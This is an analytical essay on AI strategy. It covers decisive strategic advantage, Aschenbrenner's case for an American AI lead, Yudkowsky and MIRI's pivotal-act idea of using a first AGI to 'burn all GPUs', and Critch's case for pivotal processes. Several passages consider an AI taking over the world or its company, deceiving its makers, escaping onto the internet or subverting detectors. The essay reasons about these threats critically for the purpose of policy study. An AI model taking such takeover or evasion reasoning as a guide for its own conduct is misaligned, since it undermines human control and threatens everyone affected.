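There is now some evidence on how short D could get. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, discuss estimates of whether a growing number of AI systems doing research would keep progress accelerating even as new ideas get harder to find. Progress speeds up if a quantity called r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Central estimates of r for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after AI had taken over all AI research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. The invented example assumes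 a slightly smaller speed-up, from four months to half a month.

Several things could slow a lab's progress. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, that some tasks may be hard to automate, and that a single training run can take three months or more. A lab could not double its capability every two weeks if each doubling needed a new run of that length, though it might keep improving the same model after its main training. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed and say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would matter.

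The formula also treats L as fixed, but a thief who copied the leader's model could cut it to almost nothing overnight. It also measures only capability. An AI 256 times as good at designing drones does not give its owner 256 times as many drones, because somebody has to obtain the materials, build the factories and test the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), suggest one way to turn a temporary lead into lasting power. With some cooperation from the sellers, and without a war, the leader could buy up rare earths, chipmaking materials or the best sites for power stations before anyone else saw their value.

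### From advantage to singleton

Bostrom thought people with a decisive strategic advantage might well decline to form a singleton. People dislike huge gambles, and they often refuse to do certain things whatever the payoff, settle for a good enough result, or act as they think someone in their position should. They also know that revolutions tend to disappoint the people who start them, which is a reason to hesitate before doing something irreversible and untried.

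Bostrom illustrates why conspirators fear one another by imagining a group of a hundred in which sixty take power and shut out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then do the same to the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five to the other fifteen. Any of the original hundred might end up among the losers, so all of them have some reason to follow the existing rules.

An AI need not share these inhibitions, and it might better predict how a takeover attempt would turn out. Greater technological superiority would also make a takeover easier for both humans and AIs. In an extreme case, Bostrom imagines a leader whose propaganda for global unity is so effective that most people in other countries choose to disarm. Bostrom doubts that there would be "even a cogent moral objection" if the leader meant to benefit everyone and replaced arms races with a fair and representative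 world government.

This is as near as the chapter comes to endorsing a takeover. An obvious objection is that people talked into disarming by a superhuman advertising campaign haven't consented in the way that voters do after an argument they can follow. Bostrom adds that the merits of a singleton depend on what kind it is and on what a world of several powers would look like instead. He predicts that a superintelligent power with a large enough advantage would probably use it, which is as good a reason to prevent such an advantage as to seek one.

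### A decisive lead without a fast takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, doubted that a small group could get so far ahead. In a guest contribution to Grace's summary of the chapter, he argued that new technologies usually spread, because their owners earn more by selling them widely than by keeping them to themselves. A small group with an edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he considered conceivable but unlikely.

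Christiano's figure looks less outlandish now than it did in 2014. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of them. Such companies employ thousands, so this would be very roughly a thousandfold increase in research labour, though research is only part of what Christiano meant by productivity.

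Christiano expected AI to bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. In 2019 Kokotajlo accepted that premise and argued that there was still a chance of 30 per cent or more that one project, or one AI, could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He drew on military history. Ironclad steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have beaten the whole world of 1910 about nine times in ten. He concluded from such cases that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several points in the past 300 years. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough.

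Kokotajlo used a simple model to explain how a project could get that far ahead. Every project discovers ideas and decides whether to publish or hoard them. Each can use all the published ideas plus its own secret ones. The leader needn't out-invent the rest of the world, because it has its own hoard as well as everything the others publish. Kokotajlo thought a company could live on investors' money for about five years without selling its best work, and he doubted that leaks and spying would speed up as much as research did. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

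In his illustrative story, the leading project's lead shrinks from a year to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, as he assumed at the start, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, and the lower half of that range falls short of the 30 years he had required. The story therefore works only if progress has sped up even more than he first assumed.

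Kokotajlo later found a worse problem and withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate along a motorway slip road, one three seconds behind the other, the distance between them grows, but the gap is still three seconds when they reach the motorway. If a strong wind, representing published research, pushes both cars equally and supplies 90 per cent of their acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. Similarly, a stock of secrets that gives a three-year lead at the old pace gives a lead of less than four months once everybody works ten times faster.

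The correction also affects the formula. In the invented example, the leader's advantage grew from twofold to 256-fold because progress sped up eightfold while the lead stayed at four months. If the speed-up comes entirely from research that everyone shares, the lead also shrinks eightfold, to half a month, and the leader is still only twice as capable. The case for a decisive lead therefore depends on the leader producing much of the acceleration itself and keeping it private. An AI company that used its best models only for its own research would fit that description better than a nineteenth-century manufacturer did.

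Kokotajlo still thought a slow takeoff could produce a decisive strategic advantage. He guessed that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead to gain one. By then Christiano had agreed that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, though he thought this implausible for a company. Kokotajlo replied that he was picturing a company that used AI-assisted lobbying and activism, rather than war, to take over the American government. He usually imagined that the company's AIs had already taken control of it.

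In the 2019 essay he feared that an unaligned AI in the leading project might conquer the world, but he did not expect a human group to do so. He suggested that people who had aligned their AI might hold back and help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects.

### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor to build advanced enough AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. In this account, automating AI research turns a small lead into one that nobody can close, and the leader then uses its AI to develop new weapons that can neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself. The sources given for the first step include a pitch deck for investors, in which Anthropic predicted that companies training the best models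 of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". A company raising money has an obvious reason to say this, so the deck is better evidence that the idea is appealing than that it is true.

Aschenbrenner made the fullest political case for seeking a decisive lead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to supply a billion tireless scientists, who would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with a 20- to 30-year lead in sensors, aircraft and guided weapons destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.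 Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

One weakness of the comparison is that by 1991 the coalition had spent years building its weapons and training people to use them, whereas a country a year ahead in AI would mostly have weapon designs. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would also build more factories, until the leader could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

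He goes further, arguing that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because months might separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond it. That would leave no time to build a robot army, so he focuses on what the first superintelligences could do almost at once, such as shutting down an enemy's forces by hacking or threatening its leaders and their families with small drone swarms.

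He says nuclear weapons would not save the country that fell behind. Better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and thousands of interceptors could be ready for each missile that was still launched. He calls this outcome likely but admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction there would be.

Aschenbrenner concludes that democracies must hold the lead. A dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with machines that never disobey, and test every citizen for loyalty, which would prevent the coups and uprisings that have ended past dictatorships. His case rests partly on the claim that democratic values are better, but he also says he doesn't know which values are right and trusts democracy because it lets people compete, experiment and correct their mistakes. This is a good argument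 against a Chinese monopoly, but an American monopoly would also leave foreign countries less able to correct the monopolist's mistakes. Aschenbrenner hopes Americans would resist what he calls the "terrible temptation" to use the power to crush dissent.

His other reason is safety. Making superintelligence safe might require a six-month pause in the middle of an intelligence explosion. A country with a two-year lead could pause that long and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind. This is the most practical part of his case, and it gives even people who dislike military dominance a reason to want a comfortable lead. It is also in tension with his other claims, because if a few months can decide everything, the leader will find it very hard to pause for six.

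Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty is a fanciful alternative. He argues that the arms agreements of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads and gained little by secretly building a few more. An AI treaty, in his view, would be more like an agreement to have no warheads at all, because one side could gain a decisive advantage through a secret crash programme. This argument depends on his belief that a small lead is decisive. If the need to build factories and run experiments slows the leader down, a country gains less by cheating and a treaty becomes easier to keep.

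Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear they will lose. They would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for a share of its peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in their affairs. Amodei's later plan for a coalition of democracies contains a similar bargain. Aschenbrenner's version would leave dictators in power, with whatever AI the deal allowed them, so it protects democracies better than it protects the dictators' subjects. He also concedes that rivals who saw the lead growing would have a strong incentive to attack the leader's datacentres before it was too late.

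### "It had better be us"

The strategy rests on the moral premise that somebody will hold this power, so it had better be us. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the stakes as a move in international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy", where anarchy means that no authority stands above the states. If the move is coming anyway, a country that stays out of the race on principle only chooses a lower place in the hierarchy. Its restraint protects nobody, and somebody else ends up ruling the people who would have been safer under its rule.

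The reasoning holds if someone will gain a decisive advantage whatever the democracies do, but racing could make that outcome more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if the democracies hold back, a hostile state has a 30 per cent chance of gaining the advantage, and otherwise nobody does. If they race, the democracies have a 60 per cent chance of gaining it and the hostile state has a 20 per cent chance, so the chance that somebody gains it rises to 80 per cent. Racing would cut the danger from the hostile state by a third, but it would make things worse overall if more than one in six democratic victories turned out as badly as a hostile one.

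How likely that is depends on who "we" are. Bostrom distinguishes the people who build a powerful technology from those who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and plant operators. The scientists answered to the army, which answered to the government, which answered to an electorate of about a tenth of the world's adults. "We" could mean any of these groups, and the argument is more persuasive for the electorate than for a president or chief executive whom nobody could remove once he controlled the machines.

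The premise also depends on the winner controlling its AI. Amadori and colleagues identify this as the main difference between the dominance doctrine and what they call the extinction doctrine, whose supporters expect equally rapid progress but think humans will lose control of superintelligence. If they are right, no country will hold the power, whichever finishes first. Aschenbrenner takes the risk seriously and argues that a two-year lead would give the democracies time to deal with it, but he does not show that two years would be enough.

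## The case for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his longtime colleague at MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect an unaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, including its makers. They therefore worry less about who wins the race than about how many developers become able to build one, because any of them might switch on an AI it can't control. For years they held that the first developer able to stop all the others with its AI would have to do so.

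### Why the first developer would have to act

Yudkowsky set out the premises in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster. He starts from the claim that dangerous AI will spread. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that companies use to train AI, are all over the world, and researchers keep publishing better methods. He guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. In a September 2021 debate with Ngo about the argument, he described a window of three months to two years, at best, in which only a few actors would have AGI and could all decide not to make it too powerful. These numbers are guesses, but they are compatible with Anthropic's 2026 estimate that American models were at least several months ahead of China's.

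He then argues that somebody will run such an AI unsafely. The strongest companies might all hold back, but companies with less computing power would reach the same point later. In 2022 his usual example was Facebook's AI laboratory, whose leaders he accused of openly disdaining talk of AGI safety.

An example with invented numbers illustrates why Yudkowsky thinks caution by most developers is not enough. Suppose 20 developers can each build a fatal AI, and each has a 10 per cent chance per year of running it unsafely. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. If rules cut each developer's risk to 1 per cent per year, the probability would be about 18 per cent over one year and 87 per cent over ten. Assuming independence helps Yudkowsky's case, because a bad accident or a convincing warning would make many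 developers more careful at once.

This is also why he dismisses persuasion and ordinary regulation. He imagines somebody using a language model on Twitter to improve public debate with scientifically literate arguments. He thinks that would be nice, but Facebook's laboratory would still destroy the world six months later, or an open-source group would do it a year later if somebody stopped Facebook. He accepts that the deadline would disappear if progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide, but he doesn't expect that to happen.

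Yudkowsky told Ngo that if people could stop every dangerous project by themselves, they could do it now. Since they apparently can't, he argued, the first developers with AGI must use it to do something that people could not work out how to do. He also denies that there is any "pivotal weak act", a pivotal act that an AI could perform while still too weak to be dangerous. The other developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as whoever is trying to stop them, so an AI that lets one side win has to be far more capable than both. This argument is convincing as long as the other developers remain opponents. If they came to believe that their own AI would kill them, much weaker measures might be enough to stop them.

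Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful about alignment, complained that the pivotal act framing "builds in doom by default". He suggested that the AI could instead make progress on alignment faster than humans can. He expected AI systems to become far better than people at understanding the world before they became far better at seeking power, because developers train them on intellectual problems rather than on surviving in a hostile environment. On this view, a system could be brilliant at science and still lose track of what it was doing after a week.

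Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to solve alignment would need to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which he considered more dangerous than very advanced engineering. But he thought an AI might become superhuman at proving theorems without becoming dangerous. He said he would make this the top research priority if anyone found a pivotal act that needed only theorems, but nobody had found one.

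Much of the case depends on whether Ngo or Yudkowsky is right. If fairly safe AI systems can solve alignment, the leading developer has less reason to take drastic action with its first powerful AI. But Ngo's approach also requires every other developer to adopt the solution before running a dangerous system, and Yudkowsky's second premise is that at least one of them won't.

### The least dangerous act that is strong enough

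Yudkowsky (2017) wrote in *Minimality principle* that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan for keeping the next ones from destroying the world six months later. He measured danger by the kind of thinking the plan requires of the AI, rather than by how risky its physical actions look. By this standard, a plan to talk every government into cooperating could be more dangerous than a plan to destroy equipment, even if it looks gentler, because it needs an AI that is extremely good at manipulating people.

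MIRI used "minimal aligned AGI" to mean an aligned AGI with only the capabilities needed to end the period of danger. According to *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, some readers took it to mean "minimally aligned", as if developers should do the bare minimum of alignment work and deploy at once. MIRI was describing what it would be least surprised to see if things went well, but other readers thought it was planning to build the AI itself.

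The more ambitious alternative is to ask a superintelligence to work out what humanity would want on reflection and then arrange the future accordingly. Such an AI would need to understand human values in full, and a mistake might be permanent. An AI with one limited job needs a far simpler goal. Yudkowsky's standard example of such a job is to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells and put them on a plate. This is far beyond human technology, but people can define success without settling any moral philosophy.

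A limited job also lets the makers keep the AI away from subjects it doesn't need. Yudkowsky told Ngo that the first usable alignment method would probably be 98 per cent telling the AI not to think about dangerous topics, and 2 per cent getting it to think about one such topic without finding a way to kill everybody. He also suggested limiting how much it could attend to at a time, and raising its power slowly and only as far as the job required.

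An AI built for a limited job may still have much broader abilities, however. Yudkowsky compares the problem to building a machine that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Whatever it learns about driving red cars also works for blue cars, so its makers can only hope to make it refuse to drive the blue ones. Similarly, an AI capable of a pivotal act could also kill everybody. He compares such an AI to a nuclear core that melts down unless its designers keep it stable.

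He would accept an AI that could do the job with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in making extinction less than certain. A narrow task then looks less helpful, because if the hard part is getting a powerful AI to pursue any chosen goal at all, a simpler goal removes only some of the later difficulties.

### "Burn all GPUs"

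Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", or to melt them, as he put it to Ngo. Without the chips, nobody could train a dangerous AI. He does not recommend it, because the AI would have to act all over the world, find every chip and leave everything else alone, and he thinks such an AI would be needlessly hard to align.

He chose the example because he believes every act strong enough lies outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people will consider in politics. If somebody is outraged, he can truthfully answer that he does not plan to burn all GPUs and is only using it as a mild overestimate of the power required. He told Ngo, without naming it, that he had another act in mind that was easier to align but also outside the Overton window.

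He also uses the example to test proposals for aligning AI, by asking whether they would work on a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. In his experience many proposals fail this test, either because the proposed system could never do anything so powerful or because a system that could would not be easy to align.

One reader doubted that anyone had ever felt better on hearing that Yudkowsky was not advocating this act of war, only something equally extreme. Another was reassured, because the use of a stand-in example made clear that the discussion was theoretical. The first reader seems right about the effect on most people. Keeping the real candidate secret also weakens the argument, because nobody else can check whether it is as feasible as he believes, and there may be no act that is both strong enough and safe enough to attempt.

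It was also unclear who would carry out a pivotal act. In November 2021 Yudkowsky admitted that he could not see the owners of the big AI companies, or their governments, knowingly going along with one. The closest he came to imagining it was Demis Hassabis forming a secret team at DeepMind or making an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. A reader replied that larger governments would be tempted to seize the AI from such a small country. Yudkowsky thought this problem was much easier than alignment, but he did not know how to solve it.

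### Soares on why a few people should have such power

People often asked Soares whether a small group should have so much control over everyone's future. He answered that he would rather have a competent worldwide collaboration manage the arrival of AGI. Since there isn't one, he thinks the job of preventing extinction falls to whoever is able to do it. He also doubts that a committee would do it well.

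But he agrees that it would be wrong for a few people to decide how the future goes. He wants them to remove the immediate danger and then hand all the larger questions to a process that lets people's moral views improve. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had made their morals permanent 2,000 years ago. He thinks making today's morals permanent would be a similar tragedy, whether a company, a nation or all of humanity chose them, so he also rejects an immediate, binding world vote on everything.

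He expects people who succeed at a pivotal act to behave well afterwards. With the danger gone, they could take as long as they needed. They would have shown unusual competence and good sense by aligning an AI at all. They would also know that their moral views might improve, which gives them a selfish reason not to make their current views permanent. As far as he knows, all the serious alignment researchers are already trying to work out how to avoid imposing their own values on the future.

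The last point is weaker than it looks, because it is easy to favour giving up power before you have any. A chief executive or a government could also overrule the researchers. His answer is a good reason to judge a pivotal act by how it hands power back, but it gives outsiders no way to ensure that power is handed back. One sympathetic reader objected that a future left free to develop in its own way might include torture, and that forbidding torture forever would itself fix a moral view in place.

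Some people who share most of these premises defend a weaker rule. They say that nobody should found a company to perform a pivotal act, but that a responsible team that finds itself able to perform one should do so. This rule avoids encouraging a race among people who all plan to save the world, but it still leaves each team to decide whether it is responsible and whether its AI is safe.

### Would it buy enough time?

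Soares's plan needs a long calm period after the act, and one objection from within the view is that this period might not come. Even with every rival gone, the AI may create pressure to move on quickly to a more powerful successor that will shape the future permanently. In the objector's example, Dave launches an AI that shuts down all competing projects and ensures that nobody misses the goal they aim at. The United Nations Security Council has authorised it, and a world electorate will choose the successor's goal. But the voters must choose soon, and one of the options has a flaw that nobody has noticed. If that option wins, many people choose to live happily for centuries, but the successor gradually talks nearly everyone out of living for millennia and works to shrink the population. Humanity dies out contentedly over a few dozen generations. Dave's AI does not warn the voters, because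 he made it safer to build by limiting it to a few well-defined tasks and keeping it out of discussions about goals.

One defender replied that an act that fails to buy ample time is, by definition, not pivotal. This is too strict, because Arbital's definition also includes acts that greatly improve the odds. The stricter definition wouldn't help Dave anyway, since he has to decide before he knows how much time he will get. In the example, people must hurry for no stated reason, so it does not show that the time would usually be short. It does support the objector's practical advice to start studying now what goals to give a superintelligence, instead of leaving that until after the act.

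Another objection is that people could rebuild the chips or work around their loss. Ordinary processors can do much of the same work, chip designers might learn to make hardware that the AI failed to recognise, and programmers might find methods that need fewer chips. Defenders reply that an AI capable of destroying all the GPUs could also keep anyone from replacing them. This answers the objection, but it turns a single act into continuing enforcement against people trying to get around it. The AI would have to keep running safely for as long as the danger lasted, and whoever controlled it would keep their power for just as long.

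A 2025 proposal would aim the act at people and institutions instead of hardware. This gets closer to the cause, because engineers who lose their chips still know how to make new ones. But the GPU example appealed partly because most people would lose only some computer equipment, and acting on people directly is much harder to present as a limited intervention.

### MIRI's turn to an agreed halt

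By 2025 MIRI had stopped relying on a powerful AI as the solution and was calling for an international halt. The change began with a failure in its own research. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the alignment work MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. At that point MIRI still thought an aligned AI was a more hopeful way to stop dangerous AI from spreading than a worldwide agreement, because an agreement looked so difficult to enforce.

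MIRI's January 2024 strategy update gave two reasons for reversing that judgement. First, MIRI had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. Second, the public and policymakers had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than it had predicted. In March 2023 Yudkowsky had called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and his article was the magazine's most read page for a week. Later that year Senator Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking attendees how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

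MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities. It thought these efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but everything else seemed even less likely to work. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote. She thought MIRI would achieve more through research aimed at regulators and decision-makers in AI companies, and she expected little from regulation in the next one to three years.

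Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, turned the new position into a research programme for MIRI. They want governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Governments would then use it to halt the most advanced AI development until researchers could justify resuming it, which might take decades. They also examine a plan, based on the writings of Aschenbrenner and Amodei, in which the United States races to build advanced AI and takes unilateral control of its development worldwide. They rate the risks of war, a lasting bad regime and loss of control of the AI as high under that plan, and call it unacceptably dangerous.

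MIRI kept most of Yudkowsky's premises. Barnett and Scher still expect superintelligence built soon to cause human extinction by default, and think that leaving the companies mostly alone would let dangerous abilities spread. They have little faith in simply investing in better defences, because some weapons, such as biological ones, seem much easier to use than to defend against. They also still want every dangerous project to stop, but MIRI no longer thinks its best hope is for an AI to stop them. The change brings MIRI closer to Critch, who in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts that humanity needs a large change of course but objects to getting all of it from a single actor.

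An agreed halt avoids the need to align a superintelligence first, which MIRI itself considered the least likely step in the old plan, but it depends on governments doing what Yudkowsky had thought they wouldn't. He also warned that restraint by the big developers only delays disaster while chips and methods keep improving, so Barnett and Scher ask how governments could monitor computing power and what else they could control. They admit that a halt is hard to achieve and is not a complete strategy, and they see a moderate risk that it leads to a lasting bad regime. Yudkowsky and Soares hope people will use the time to make themselves more intelligent, perhaps by running human minds on computers, and then work out alignment.

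## The case against acting alone

Andrew Critch accepts most of the reasoning behind a pivotal act, but in two posts in 2022 he denied that it gives the first developer of AGI good reason to shut down the others by force. He also argued that planning to do so makes disaster more likely, even if nobody carries out the plan.

Critch uses "force" to mean methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. A lab might hack into its competitors' computers and destroy their data, or send tiny robots to wreck their chips. It might use AI to run a mass media campaign that gets competitors closed by legal means, or show off its powers and tell them to shut down "or else". Critch had heard dozens of people argue for such a plan. Some were exaggerating for fun, but at least a dozen were serious.

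### Harm from the plan itself

Critch expects the trouble to start with hiring, because a lab that plans to attack every other lab needs employees who will help or at least tolerate the plan. Such people find it hard to work in good faith with outsiders, and other institutions notice and keep their distance. As the lab grows, its employees no longer all know one another, and a new employee who questions the plan looks like a potential traitor. Critch adds that a chief executive should be nervous about employing people who will break into other companies for the greater good, because one of them might leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the chief executive for a different idea of the greater good.

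Staff change jobs, so competitors will probably hear about a lab's plan to take power alone. They then have reason to fear for their property, and even for their lives if the attack goes wrong, so their best protection is to finish their own AI first. Each lab also has its own theory of how to make AI safe, and only the winner will get to try its theory. If the plotting lab wins, it will be under pressure to use its AI before anyone can stop the lab, at the time when it most needs to check that the AI is safe.

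These are predictions, and the evidence for them is thin. The 2017 OpenAI emails show that such fears are real. Musk feared an AGI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, and Sutskever feared one under Musk. Wei Dai, who has argued against MIRI's plans since 2004, goes further in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), claiming that MIRI's early ambition to build a world-altering AI predictably inspired DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that Dai was confusing MIRI's attempt to build such an AI with its efforts to tell everyone how important such an AI would be. Byrnes doubts that Hassabis founded DeepMind to beat MIRI, and guesses that he expected MIRI to fail. This seems right, and it makes MIRI's publicity a better explanation for the new competitors than fear of its plan.

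One of Critch's readers made a related objection, that AI developers already have enough reasons to race, so one more hardly matters. This weakens Critch's claim about racing but not his claims about hiring and trust. The same reader thought a lab's attitude toward pivotal acts before it built AGI was irrelevant, because an aligned AGI would talk its makers into or out of a pivotal act, whichever was best. But the damage Critch describes happens while the lab is still building the AGI, and its makers would also have to know they could trust its advice.

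### Where the inference fails

Critch attacks the argument that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to destroy other projects' hardware. Its premises are that AGI could cause extinction unless its makers align it very carefully, and that if the first group allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build one that causes extinction.

Critch accepts both premises but would change one word, so that the argument reads "if the *world* allows" other projects to continue. The original wording implies that only the first group could stop them, which is the point in dispute. He thinks the central fallacy is assuming that an AI company must do everything itself, when a company with an AGI can ask others to act.

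He thinks the argument also leaves out the possibility that other people may change their minds. A company will probably develop surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI, and it can demonstrate them to neutral, influential people who had thought such capabilities impossible or harmless. Those people can then help bring in regulation. MIRI later turned to policy partly because the public was more receptive than expected, which gives his view some support.

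It is also a mistake to conclude that AI developers should own a weapon because one is needed. Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse devices. Governments or others could use them if an AGI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country was building one unsafely. But he doesn't want the companies racing to build AGI to plan such attacks, and he especially doesn't want an AGI to carry them out, because it might be deceiving its makers.

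Critch is right that the conclusion does not follow from those two premises, but Yudkowsky also holds that others will soon catch up and that people cannot stop them without an AGI's help. If both are true, asking outsiders for help achieves nothing. To answer Yudkowsky's version of the argument, Critch needs to show that governments could respond in time.

### The pivotal process

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes reaching the same result through many people and institutions instead, which he calls a pivotal process. He agrees with Yudkowsky that no AI weak enough to be safe could stop all the others, but he draws the opposite lesson, that nobody should try to get the whole change from one place if concentrating so much power is unsafe.

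His example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of pulse emitters physically shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each did a part, with some designing the emitters and others installing them in their own territories.

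Critch thinks the process is safer because it can change the world gradually. He also thinks it is easier in some ways, because nobody has to staff a lab with people willing to act like villains, and other countries aren't repeatedly alarmed that someone is about to change everything without asking them. He admits that the process requires solving a great many coordination problems, and he does not predict that humanity will solve them.

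Critch asked his readers to assume for the sake of argument that the immune system would work, but several declined. Yudkowsky complained that Critch had left out who would run the emitters and what would happen to countries that refused. Others doubted that the system could recognise a rogue AI. Imprecise detectors, they argued, would either shut down harmless computers or miss dangerous AIs. Precise detectors would fall behind new AI systems unless they were updated, and a clever AI could attack the update process or the people who ran it.

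A single lab that built the same system would have all these problems too. A reader also asked what an American system should do if it detects a rogue AI in China or Russia, and involving many governments does help with that. An American lab would have to attack equipment in another nuclear power's territory, but if China had installed its own emitters, the Chinese government could decide what to do.

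Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to giving up on pivotal acts. He worried that flaws would be harder to see in a plan with many steps and participants, and that committees would slow down the most careful developers just when they had the least time. He also distinguished two meanings of "safer". When American regulators blocked tests early in the Covid-19 pandemic, they reduced the risk of harm *from the tests*, but many more people came to harm because there were so few tests. Similarly, a lab that refuses to attempt a pivotal act may pose less danger itself but leave the world in greater danger overall.

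Another researcher answered that the usual idea of a pivotal act makes people overlook small changes that add up. For example, a programme might have an 80 per cent chance of getting a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. He gave planned pivotal acts a 2 to 5 per cent chance of being the solution. Bensinger gave pivotal processes the same chance of being how the future is saved, if it is saved. Both figures were guesses, but the disagreement gives each of them some reason to keep studying the other's option.

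### Is it easier to act alone?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought Critch had listed problems with planning to act alone without showing that they were worse than the problems of getting all the major governments to act together. Wentworth believed that aiming for a unilateral act made success several orders of magnitude more likely, even after other people reacted to the plan, and that this outweighed every other consideration.

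Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act apart from the intentions leading up to it, and that nobody can build a project capable of such an act without first causing fear and panic in other labs and institutions. Wentworth said he had already allowed for this.

The dispute depends on how likely humanity is to survive without a pivotal act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that planning an act adds 2 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival, because the act might work, but makes every other route to survival a tenth less likely. If the other routes together offer a 50 per cent chance, the plan adds 2 points but subtracts 5; if they offer only 5 per cent, it subtracts just half a point. The plan is worthwhile only when the other routes together offer less than 20 per cent. Above that level, planning an act would do more harm than good even if the act were hundreds of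 times as likely to succeed as an agreement between governments.

People who expect almost certain disaster will find a pivotal act attractive because they think there is little left to lose. Bensinger rejected the suggestion that he wanted a desperate gamble. He compared a pivotal act to the key for a particular lock, which you need however you feel about risk. But if he is wrong that a pivotal act is necessary, the people pursuing one will have frightened everyone for nothing.

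Wentworth and Yudkowsky both doubted that governments would act, and pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Wentworth said that the world still had not banned this research, despite having plenty of frightening demonstrations and ideas for regulating it. A ban on dangerous AI should be harder to get, because people already know what a plague looks like and gain-of-function research doesn't make anyone a fortune. Yudkowsky told Critch to get that research banned first, and then they could talk about "the much more difficult thing". Critch said he might take Yudkowsky's side of the bet if he were watching from outside the universe, but he didn't think it was productive to give up on mainstream institutions.

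The comparison is a good reason not to expect a scary demonstration to be enough, but it is weaker evidence of what governments will do about AI. One reader pointed out that an AI shown to be capable of overthrowing a government would threaten the state itself, whereas a dangerous virus mainly threatens individuals. Another replied that Covid-19 had severely strained both the American and Chinese states. A year later, Wentworth wrote that he deserved to lose at least some credit for his comment because the world had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development, though he still did not expect a ban.

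Acting alone may also be harder than Wentworth assumed. An engineer who had worked on hardware and software systems estimated that devising a solution was less than 1 per cent of the work of building it. A lab that wanted chip-destroying robots would need custom machines, new factories, billions of dollars and many contractors. Even standard electronic components normally took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive, and some took a year during the shortage at the time. The engineer also expected a technician to get drunk and brag about the robots in a bar long before they were ready. Another reader added that every government would treat the lab as an enemy after the attack, so its AI would also need to hold off their armies.

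Defenders replied that a superintelligence might find a quicker way, perhaps by designing something that grows and copies itself as living things do. The engineer answered that somebody would still have to build the first one. Nobody can rule out a shortcut, but a lab that plans to act alone and can't count on one still needs cooperation from suppliers and workers, and probably the tolerance of its own government.

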